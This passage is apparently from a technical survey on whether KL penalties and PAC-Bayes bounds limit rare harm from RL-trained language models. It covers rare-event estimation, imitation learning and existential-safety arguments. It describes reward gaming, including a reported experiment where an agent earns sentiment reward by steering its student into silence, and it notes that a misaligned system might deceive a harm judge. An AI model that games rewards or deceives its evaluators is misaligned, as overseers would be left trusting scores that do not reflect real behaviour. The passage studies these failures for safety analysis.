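Monteiro Paes and colleagues also replace Mroueh's square-root limit on the gain in reward with an exact formula for the gain of the optimum, β · (KL(Q\*‖P) + KL(P‖Q\*)). The formula follows from averaging log(Q\*/P) = r/β − log Z under Q\* and under P, then subtracting the second average from the first. With normal rewards the two divergences are equal and the formula gives exactly the square-root limit. In the example with K = 2 and β = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 · (2 + 2) = 2.

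### Does the harm formula survive imperfect training?

The equation that identified Q\* as the optimum also measures how far any other system is from it. If a system Q falls short of the best possible value of the training objective by ε, then

KL(Q‖Q\*) = ε/β.

Liu proves the same identity for agents that take many steps in a random environment, including agents whose choices depend on the whole history. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) derives a one-step version for networks that can represent only some distributions. The best distribution such a network can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence from Q\*.

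The event bound now applies with Q\* in place of P, so the harm rate q satisfies d(q‖q\*) ≤ ε/β. In the example with a harmful reward of 3, the optimal value of the objective is 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 1. The table shows how much harm a small shortfall allows.

| Share of the optimal objective achieved | KL from the optimum (nats) | Ceiling on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.0055% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.55% |
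| 95% | 0.1 | 2.0% |

A system that achieves 99% of the optimal objective can therefore have a harm rate 100 times that of the optimum. To keep the factor below 10, training would have to come within about 0.04% of the optimal value. This happens for the same reason that KL budgets are weak for rare harm, except that the base distribution is now Q\* and the budget is a training error that nobody controls precisely.

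The 2026 results suggest much larger shortfalls. When a trained system and the optimum have the same divergence from the base, ε is the difference in their average rewards. As a rough estimate, if the best GRPO run on the safety task reached its gain at the full 9.14 nats, where the optimum gains 2.764, the difference is 0.65. β at that point is the slope of the optimum's reward curve, which flattens as KL grows, so β is at most 2.764/9.14, or 0.30. The trained system is then at least 2.1 nats from the optimum on average. At 2.1 nats, the ceiling on its harm rate is 19% even if the optimum's own harm rate is one in a million.

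A shortfall is not itself evidence of harm. In the normal example, the untrained base is 2 nats from the optimum and is the safest system considered. The extra divergence of PPO and GRPO may come from harmless changes of style. But the developer cannot establish that from the formula for q\* and has to rely on the bound from P or on some fact about the training algorithm.

### Errors in the reward

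Errors in the learned reward carry over into Q\*. If the learned reward r is the true reward plus an error, then exp(r/β) is the product of an exponential of the true reward and an exponential of the error, so Q\* is the optimum for the true reward, tilted a second time by the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain why a weaker penalty makes reward hacking worse. The error is divided by β inside the exponential, so its influence can grow exponentially as β falls.

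Kwa and colleagues identify a case where this does no damage. In their Theorem 4, the true utility V and the error X are independent under the base and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The average of V under the optimum then grows without limit as β falls to zero. The paper's proof is circular because it assumes this growth, but the result follows directly from independence. Tilting by X doesn't change the distribution of V, so V has the same distribution as it would with an error-free reward at the same β. This argument requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. If the error is exponentially distributed, Z becomes infinite at small β and there is no optimum.

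Independent error still uses up part of the budget. If the utility V and the error X are both standard normal and K is 2 nats, half of the divergence goes into raising X, and average utility rises by 1.41 instead of 2. Harm still becomes rarer if it consists of outputs with very low utility. For example, the probability that V is below −4.75 falls from one in a million to about one in three billion.

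Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening it make the result false. Suppose V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and otherwise zero. The error averages zero at every value of V. But the highest rewards come almost entirely from outputs with large errors, which all have a V of at most 1. With ever stronger optimization, the average of V approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, for a system that selects outputs above a reward threshold, but it is 1 there too.)

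They think dependence between error and utility also explains why true quality fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments, although rewards appeared light-tailed. Outputs that earn high rewards by mistake may have features that people dislike. The simulation by Wachi and colleagues had this kind of dependence, since the learned reward was noisier on unsafe outputs than on safe ones. This form of error is the most worrying for a safety guarantee because it raises m₁ without raising m₀.

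Ordinary training of reward models can leave the relation between m₁ and m₀ undetermined. Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one to the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe data in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding a constant M to the reward of every helpful answer and subtracting it from the reward of every refusal changes none of these comparisons, so the training loss is the same for any M. If all the harmful outputs are helpful answers and all the harmless ones are refusals, this shift multiplies the odds of harm by e^(2M/β), which is about 3,000 when β = 0.5 and M = 2.

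Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ from one model to the next. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between the true reward of the resulting optimum and the best possible value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The constant in the proof can be as large as e^(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute reward, so the theorem guarantees little for a handful of models at a small β. It also assumes that the errors average out to zero. Sycophancy violates this assumption if it comes from raters who prefer agreement, because every model trained on their judgements will have the same bias.

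## Bounds when harm has been measured only on samples

The bounds so far take the base rate p as known. In practice a developer has only test results, and can use them to bound harm in two ways. The first is to test the base distribution, derive an upper limit on p, and then allow for the divergence between P and Q. The second is to test the candidate policies themselves and correct for having picked one by its results. KL divergence appears in both calculations, as the divergence between P and Q in the first and as part of the correction for selection in the second. Ten nats make the first bound nearly useless but only double the second.

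### Auditing the base distribution

Suppose n independent outputs from P contain no harm. If the base rate of harm is p, this happens with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, and use that value for p in the event bound d(q‖p) ≤ K. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n.

| Outputs tested, none harmful | Limit on p | Ceiling on q, K = 0.1 | Ceiling on q, K = 1 | Ceiling on q, best-of-16 |
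|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 27% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 18% | 0.48% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1.3% | 11% | 0.0048% |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.000048% |

With a budget of 1 nat, 100,000 times as much testing lowers the ceiling less than fourfold. The ceiling depends on p only through its logarithm, so mistakes about p also have little effect on it. If a developer believes p is one in a million and it is really one in 100,000, the true ceiling is 11.8% instead of 9.5%. Under best-of-16, the same mistake makes the ceiling ten times too low. Accurate estimates of very small base rates therefore matter far more to a developer who can cap the likelihood ratio than to one who has only a KL budget.

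### Estimating rates too low to sample

Direct sampling needs about 3 million harmless outputs to show that a harm is rarer than one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer because the tester draws outputs from an altered model that causes the harm more often. The tester gives each harmful output y a weight of P(y) divided by its probability under the altered model, gives harmless outputs a weight of zero, and averages the weights over all draws. The expected value of this average is exactly p. For example, if a harm has probability 0.0001 under P and the altered model makes every harmful output 1,000 times as likely, 500 draws contain about 50 harmful outputs with a weight of 0.001 each, and the estimate is about 0.0001.

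In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the altered model by adding to the target model's activations a vector that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

They also showed how much testing each request only once can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to be safe. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

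For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that the Phi-4 model would answer harmfully 5 times in a trillion. For the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. With a budget of 1 nat, this raises the ceiling on q only from 4.6% to 24%. The KL bound was already so weak at the lower rate that using the higher one hardly matters.

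Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge harm, and that a capable misaligned system might deceive this judge. They also tested only fixed sets of prompts and single replies.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. They train the altered model to favour a stand-in for the event that gives a useful signal before the event itself occurs, and penalize it for concentrating on a few ways of producing the event. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used for training. They tested it on small models (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters)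 and on events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens.

On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the error for events below 10⁻⁷ stayed within about 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16, in 95% of repeated runs. If a tester estimates a harm's rate at one in 100 million when the true rate is 1.6 in 10 million, the ceiling at 1 nat is 8.2%, not the 6.8% calculated from the estimate. A more serious danger is that the altered model misses an entire way of causing the harm. The weights of the sampled outputs can then look stable while the estimate is far too low, and Yang and colleagues note that observed weights cannot guarantee that the altered model covers paths nobody has seen.

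Two other methods avoid building an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts sampling toward partial texts that seem more likely to end in the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies rare failures caused by unusual inputs, and searches among the model's internal activations because text is discrete and hard to adjust gradually. It distinguishes finding one failure from estimating the probability of failure. A KL bound depends on that probability, so a red team's list of successful attacks cannot replace an estimate of p.

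A developer who already has Q could test Q itself. If 10,000 outputs of Q contain no harm, q is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, whatever the KL divergence. The same number of clean tests on P shows only that q is below 18% when the KL divergence is 1 nat. The direct test of Q is valid only if its results played no part in choosing Q. Testing P makes more sense when one audit has to cover many later systems, or when harm takes years to appear and only P has a long record.

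### Choosing a policy by its test results

Suppose a developer has 22,026 candidate policies, each with a true harm rate of 0.1%, and their failures are independent. Each has about a one in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 tests without harm, so on average about one will pass. The developer picks that candidate and claims a harm rate below 0.03%, but its true rate is 0.1%.

PAC-Bayes bounds account for this kind of selection. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error is small with high probability. P, called the prior, is now a distribution over policies instead of outputs, and the developer fixes it before any testing. A natural choice gives every candidate the same probability. Q, the posterior, is the distribution from which the developer draws a policy after seeing the results. If the developer picks one policy, Q gives it probability 1.

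For a policy w, let R(w) be its true harm rate and Rₙ(w) the rate observed in n tests. The derivation starts with a single policy and shows that, averaged over all possible test results,

E[exp(n · d(Rₙ(w)‖R(w)))] ≤ 2√n.

For each k, multiplying the probability of k harms in the tests by the exponential gives the probability of k harms under a true rate of k/n, because R(w) cancels. The left side is therefore the sum of these probabilities for k from 0 to n. Most of them are of order 1/√n, so the sum grows like √n. For n = 10,000, the sum is about 126, while 2√n is 200.

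The same limit holds when we also average over policies drawn from P, because P does not depend on the tests. By Markov's inequality, the average of the exponential over P is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to f(w) = n · d(Rₙ(w)‖R(w)) bounds the average of f under Q by KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ). Finally, the binary KL is convex, so its value at the average rates is at most its average value. This gives

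d(observed harm‖true harm) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n,

where both rates are averages over Q. Q enters only in the Donsker–Varadhan step, which holds for every Q, so with probability 1−δ the bound covers all possible choices at once. The developer may use any procedure to choose, including one that nobody can analyse. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, credit the inequality to Seeger and Langford, with an improvement by Maurer.

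When the tests show no harm, the left side is −log(1−R), which is at least the true harm rate R. With a KL divergence of 10 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the true rate is at most (10 + 9.9)/10,000, or about 0.2%. Picking one of 22,026 policies gives a KL divergence of 10 nats from a uniform prior, so this limit applies to the example, where the true rate was 0.1%. If the chosen policy had caused 10 harms in its tests, the limit would be 0.45%. McAllester's earlier form of the bound, which follows from this one by Pinsker's inequality, gives 3.2% for a policy with no observed harm.

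### Why the KL is divided by n

In the event bound, the system may diverge from P by K nats on each output. Over 10,000 independent outputs the total divergence is 10,000K, so the average per output is still K. In the PAC-Bayes bound, the KL divergence measures how far the test results moved the choice of policy. The developer makes that choice once, and all n tests provide evidence about the policy chosen. *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi, 2023) describes the result as a guarantee that performance on future data matches performance on the sample, up to a complexity term of KL/n.

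After 10,000 tests that found no harm, using ten nats of KL divergence to choose a policy raises the upper bound on harm by only 0.1 percentage points. However, ten nats per output are enough to raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 22,026 to certainty.

The divergence between the posterior and prior over policies is not interchangeable with the divergence between policies' outputs. With a uniform prior over two policies, the posterior's divergence from the prior is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the policies never produce the same output. A small change in a model's outputs may come from an update to millions of weights that puts the posterior millions of nats from any prior a developer could have written down in advance. A developer who puts a measured output divergence into the PAC-Bayes formula and divides by n therefore gets a number that is not guaranteed to bound expected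 harm.

### What breaks the PAC-Bayes bound

**Independent tests.** The n tests must be independent draws from the conditions of actual use. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, and each prompt produces either only harmful replies or none. Then there are only 100 independent tests, and the limit in the example rises from 0.2% to 16%. Independence also fails when an agent's next situation depends on its last action. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) cites versions of the bound for several kinds of dependent data, including Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before.

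The ordinary bound also requires the number of tests, n, to be fixed in advance, so it is no longer guaranteed to hold if a tester keeps going until the results look good. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show how to extend any PAC-Bayes bound so that it holds for all n at once, which makes it only slightly looser.

**Bounded harm.** The bound applies to harm scores between 0 and 1, so losses must be rescaled to fit that range. If the worst possible loss is $1 billion, a limit of 0.2% on the expected score still allows an expected loss of $2 million per use. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to unbounded losses with sub-Gaussian or sub-gamma tails, and *More PAC-Bayes bounds* includes a version for losses with a finite second moment. Limited tests cannot confirm these assumptions about the tail.

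The bound assumes that the prior was chosen without seeing the test results used to compute it. A developer who sets the prior after seeing those results can put all its probability on the policy that did best, which makes the KL divergence zero. Suppose there are 485 million candidates, all with a true harm rate of 0.2%. About one of them will pass 10,000 tests without harm, and the bound with zero divergence would wrongly put its harm rate below 0.1%. One valid way to use data in the prior is to split the tests, choose the prior with one part and compute the bound on the other.

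The correction is unnecessary with enough fresh tests, meaning tests that played no part in the choice. If 10,000 fresh tests show no harm, the harm rate is at most 0.046% with 99% confidence, less than a quarter of the 0.2% in the PAC-Bayes example. The PAC-Bayes bound is useful when tests are expensive and developers reuse them.

Developers often test a system, change it, and test it again on the same suite. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results showing that limiting the information revealed by earlier stages limits the bias in later ones. For example, suppose a developer runs 100 rounds on the same 10,000 tests and learns only "pass" or "fail" each time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, each leading to one final policy. With a uniform prior over the sequences, the KL divergence is 69 nats, so a final policy with no observed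 harm has a true rate of at most 0.8%. If the developer reads the transcripts instead, each round can reveal far more than one bit.

### Selection measured in bits

A related result needs no prior. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes many estimates from the same data and decides which to report after seeing them. Let I be the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise in the data. If the error of each estimate is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

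|average reported value − average true value| ≤ σ√(2I).

If each estimate is an average over n independent tests and σ is the scale for a single test, the bound is σ√(2I/n).

The mutual information is zero if the analyst decides what to report before seeing the data. It is log m nats if the analyst reports the largest of m independent, identically distributed normal estimates, so picking the best of 1,024 gives 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. Picking at random among the top m₀ of m gives log(m/m₀). For the top 10 of 1,000 that is 4.6 nats, the same as the KL divergence of a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of outputs. In both cases, halving the fraction kept adds one bit.

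Jiao and colleagues give a proof that uses only the data-processing inequality and the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For each estimate, they compare its distribution when the analyst chooses it with its distribution over all datasets. The Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds the difference between the two means in terms of the KL divergence between the distributions. Averaged over the analyst's choices, these divergences are at most the mutual information.

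This bound is loose for rare harm. A harm rate is an average of yes/no outcomes, which are sub-Gaussian with σ = ½. That value suits outcomes as variable as a fair coin toss, but rare harms vary much less. In the example with 22,026 policies, the choice uses at most 10 nats, so the bound limits the average gap between observed and true harm to 2.2 percentage points, while the actual gap was 0.1 points. The bound also applies only to the average over repeated experiments, so it does not limit the gap in any one set of tests.

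Mutual information is the wrong measure for heavy-tailed measurements. If the estimates have finite variance but no other limit on their tails, Jiao and colleagues bound the bias from choosing among m estimates by σ√(m−1), where σ is each estimate's standard deviation. For 1,024 estimates, that bound is 32σ, compared with 3.7σ for normal errors.

### Generalization bounds for trained language models

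PAC-Bayes is hard to apply to a large model because training can move the model to any of an enormous number of parameter settings. One standard prior halves the probability of an update for each additional bit needed to describe it, so an update of C bits adds about 0.69 · C nats to the KL divergence. A modest update of one million 16-bit numbers would add about 11 million nats. With 10,000 tests, that is about 1,100 nats per test, and the bound would be vacuous.

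Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this by drastically compressing the update. They first train a strong model without restrictions, then train a second one to imitate it using an update with as few as one adjustable number. The bound still holds because its penalty depends only on the final update, not on the search that produced it. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the trained model's measured accuracy.

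These guarantees are useful for accuracy, but the same precision would be useless for catastrophes, because a margin of one percentage point is 10,000 times a one-in-a-million harm rate. Zhu and colleagues also leave out environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences, usually with a KL penalty. The paper bounds the gap between the score a developer computes on samples and the true objective by three terms.

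The first is sampling error, which contains the PAC-Bayes divergence between distributions over model parameters. Selecting one of M saved versions of the model contributes log M to this divergence, or 3 nats for 20 versions. With 10,000 prompts, one reply to each, 99% confidence, a penalty weight of 0.1 and log-ratios limited to between −5 and 5, the sampling error is at most 0.09 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If every reply takes the same compute to generate, new prompts tighten the bound more than additional replies to old ones.

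The second term is the reward model's root mean squared error on its own training data, multiplied by e^(D/2) to account for the shift to the trained model's outputs. Here D is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is never smaller than the KL divergence. Xu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 9.2 nats with a KL penalty, so the factor would be about 100 or more if the reward model had learned from the reference model's outputs. A reward error of 1% would then make the whole bound vacuous.

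The third term comes from clipping. Trainers estimate the KL divergence by averaging sampled log-ratios, and often clip extreme values to stabilize training. Tang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the penalty weight times the average amount clipped, and that more data does not reduce it. They recommend a threshold that clips a certain fraction of the log-ratios, which depends on the sample size. For 10,000 prompts with one reply each and 99% confidence, the fraction is about 7%. They concede that setting the threshold from the same sample is only a heuristic, because their theorems assume a threshold fixed beforehand.

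Clipping is a problem for a harm bound because it lowers the large log-ratios that rare harms produce. The earlier system raised a one-in-a-million harm to 1% with a divergence of 0.082 nats. If the trainer clips log-ratios at 5, the harmful outputs count as 5 instead of 9.2, and the measured divergence is 0.040 nats. The event bound then gives a ceiling of 0.53%, although the harm occurs in 1% of outputs. Developers who use a measured divergence as a harm budget have to compute it from unclipped log-ratios.

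## When the base distribution is only a learned imitation of a trusted one

Every bound so far depends on the harm rate of the base distribution P. A base model that imitates trustworthy people can do things they never would, and an optimizer can make those things common. Developers who call a base model safe are often thinking of the people it learned from.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

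Let T be the trusted distribution, such as the actions of careful human demonstrators. Imitation learning trains P to give high probability to examples drawn from T, which makes KL(T‖P) small. A harm bound that relies on the demonstrators' record needs a limit on KL(Q‖T) instead.

Cohen and colleagues prove with a two-outcome example that limits on KL(T‖P) and KL(Q‖P) do not bound KL(Q‖T). Suppose T never produces the harmful outcome and P produces it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(T‖P) is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. If Q equals P, KL(Q‖P) is zero, but KL(Q‖T) is infinite because Q sometimes produces the harmful outcome and T never does. Lowering the 0.5% without reaching zero brings KL(T‖P) arbitrarily close to zero, but KL(Q‖T) stays infinite. KL divergence has no triangle inequality that would prevent this.

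A small KL(T‖P) limits the imitator's harm rate p only weakly. If the demonstrators never cause the harm, the data-processing inequality gives log(1/(1−p)) ≤ KL(T‖P). If KL(T‖P) is 0.01 nats over a whole reply, the imitator can therefore have a harm rate of 1%, which an optimizer with a KL budget of 1 nat can raise to 36%. If KL(T‖P) is instead 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the total is 10 nats and the inequality guarantees only that p ≤ 99.995%.

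The divergence that training controls is useful for showing that an imitator performs well. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds how much reward agents lose, compared with an expert, when they start from a clone of the expert's policy. One term of the bound is proportional to KL(expert‖clone), averaged over the situations the expert visits. This average leaves out situations the expert never visits, which a harm bound must also cover.

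Training an imitator to keep the opposite divergence small, KL(imitator‖expert), takes stronger assumptions. For one kind of feedback, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* assumes that no sequence of events is more than a fixed factor more likely under the imitator than under the expert. That assumption alone would cap the imitator's harm rate at that factor times the expert's. The learner also gets no feedback in states that nobody visits during training.

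### Behaviour that more data cannot rule out

Suppose an assistant imitates a clerk who always checks an invoice before paying it. The assistant is Bayesian, so it gives each hypothesis about the clerk a weight, updates the weights after each action it observes, and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. One hypothesis, with a weight of 99.9%, is that the clerk always checks. The other, with a weight of 0.1%, is that the clerk checks until the first foreign invoice arrives and pays without checking after that. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about domestic invoices until then, so observing a million of them leaves the weights unchanged.

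When the first foreign invoice arrives, the imitator pays at once with probability 0.1%. This is excellent by the standard of its training, because KL(T‖P) at this step is 0.001 nats. But an optimizer rewarded for fast payment can make immediate payment certain with a KL divergence from the imitator of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Further immediate payments add no divergence, because the imitator treats the first one as the clerk's own action and drops the hypothesis that the clerk always checks.

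Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues generalizes this to Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that assigns each computable hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits. Trusted people choose the first actions, and the imitator predicts how they would continue. The proof has five steps.

1. Pick a simple event E that has never happened before, and suppose that it happens now.
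2. Take any program the imitator considers and add an instruction: once E has happened, search for actions that earn close to the maximum reward and take those. The addition costs at most Δ bits. These describe E, the reward function and a number that sets the reward target, plus a constant amount of code for the search.
3. The modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. Both made identical predictions until E happened, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio.
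4. Every program has such a modified version, so the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. After E, they all follow the reward-maximizing policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under that policy.

The log-likelihood ratio between the reward-maximizing policy and the imitator never exceeds Δ · log 2, so the KL divergence is at most about 0.69Δ nats for the rest of the agent's life. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, but the proof multiplies by it.) This bound does not depend on the demonstrators' behaviour, so it holds even if they would never act as the policy does. Because the proof bounds every ratio, a max-divergence cap of the same size would also allow the policy.

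An agent can benefit without being in a new situation. By the chain rule, copying the imitator until E happens adds no KL divergence, so the agent can use its whole KL budget afterwards.

More training data only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step T is an unprecedented event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. However, the proof lets the agent wait for any length of time, and a real system may be retired before the next simple event occurs. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since unprecedented road conditions keep occurring despite enormous datasets.

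The theorem gives no value for Δ. If the added instructions took 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, the policy would use 21 nats of the KL budget. At 1,000 bits, it would use 693 nats, far more than the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in the paper's experiments. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate a budget of 693 nats in about 69,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore strongest as a claim about scaling, that collecting more demonstrations does not justify a much larger budget.

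It is also uncertain how far the result applies to neural networks, which do not weigh programs by length. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They also ran an experiment because the theory might not hold in practice.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended at 256 tokens.

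Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it, the agent never started learning. They then built the budget into the network, which outputs at each token the share of the remaining nats to use. They trained three agents with 20 nats per episode and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

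An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget on an early switch to silence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. Ten nats were too few for that switch, and the agent achieved silence only part of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts.

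| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20.

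To link the result to the theorem, Cohen and colleagues argue that a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence surely appears in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations in the training data. The agent would then be more than 10 nats (log 22,026) from the people who wrote the data, although it is within 10 nats of the model. The one-in-22,000 figure is a guess, and the calculation only works if the agent is almost always silent. If an agent were silent in only half its episodes, a training rate as low as one in 2 billion would be compatible with a divergence of 10 nats.

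Staying silent adds little KL divergence, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because human writers might also continue a transcript of empty replies with more empty replies. The important question is whether Mixtral makes the initial switch to silence too likely, and the experiment had no human distribution to compare it with. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment did not confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple. The outcome was bad teaching in one game with one base model, which they call "not catastrophic".

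The paper by Cohen and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, and no replication seems to have followed. In an online discussion, one reader compared the work to adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an image makes a classifier fail. The reader suggested also penalizing divergence in high-level summaries of the text, where a conversation of empty replies would look strange, but this idea remains untested.

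### Auditing the imitator

The change-of-measure inequalities still hold here, and the event bound is correct when P is the imitator and p is the imitator's own harm rate. At the clerk's first foreign invoice, p is 0.1%, so the ceiling reaches 100% at 6.9 nats, which is exactly the optimizer's KL divergence from the imitator. The mistake is to use the clerk's harm rate, which is zero, as p.

Developers therefore have to measure harm on the imitator. They have to measure it over whole episodes because an agent can use part of its KL budget once to change its behaviour, then keep the new behaviour without using more. In the chat experiment, developers checking single tokens would have found little wrong with a newline or an end marker.

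An audit bounds the imitator's failure rate only for the mix of situations it tests. Suppose each test episode contains one invoice, one in 10,000 is a first foreign invoice, and the imitator pays carelessly only on those, at a rate of one in 1,000. Its overall rate of careless payment is then one in 10 million, and 3 million clean tests would support a bound of one in a million for that mix of invoices. If the company opens a foreign branch, the rate on the branch's first invoice is one in 1,000. Rare-event methods can estimate low probabilities within a situation, but the tester still has to supply the situation.

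Testers can invent situations, for instance by feeding the imitator foreign invoices or future dates. Each one helps, but in Theorem 1 the harmful hypotheses behave normally until an event that has never occurred, so tests without that event provide no evidence about them. The risk depends on the optimizer. An agent that learned only from episodes without foreign invoices never received a reward for treating them differently, but one that plans ahead or continues to learn after deployment could discover the opportunity by itself.

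If nothing optimizes against the imitator, a behavior with a 0.1% probability stays at 0.1%. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people is unlikely to cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and a system that did would be easy to tell from a person. One of the six counterarguments they discuss is that an imitator might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert well-timed errors. They reply that a hypothesis that produces the same data without such beings is simpler and would receive more weight. If they are right, an imitator is reasonable to build by itself, and the danger comes from optimizing against it.

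### An imitator that underestimates

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that avoids the problem by being pessimistic. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

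With α = 0.0001, the imitator of the clerk keeps both hypotheses. They agree about domestic invoices, so it handles those without asking the clerk. At the first foreign invoice, one hypothesis gives probability zero to paying at once and the other gives probability zero to checking. The imitator therefore gives both actions probability zero and asks the clerk. The clerk's answer rules out the wrong hypothesis, so the imitator never asks about foreign invoices again.

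The later paper by Cohen and colleagues uses this imitator as the base distribution for a KL budget. Call it P_low. As long as the true hypothesis about the demonstrators is among those it keeps, P_low(y) ≤ T(y) for every sequence of actions y. Then log(Q(y)/P_low(y)) is at least log(Q(y)/T(y)), and averaging under Q gives

KL(Q‖P_low) ≥ KL(Q‖T).

A system within b nats of P_low is therefore within b nats of the demonstrators, as the harm bound requires. Anything the demonstrators never do has probability zero under P_low, so a system with a finite budget must also give it probability zero. The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

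Uncertainty now uses up part of the budget as well. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, an optimizer that always acts by itself diverges from P_low by at least log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If they add up to zero, the divergence is infinite whichever action it takes. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the optimizer to decline to act, and recommend that it ask a person whenever it declines.

This fixes only the assumption about the base distribution. For harms that the demonstrators do sometimes cause, the guarantee is as weak as it would be with a perfect copy of them. If they cause a harm at a rate of one in a million, a budget of 10 nats still allows a rate of up to 76%.

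### The price of pessimism

In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. There were 531,441 possible demonstrators. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

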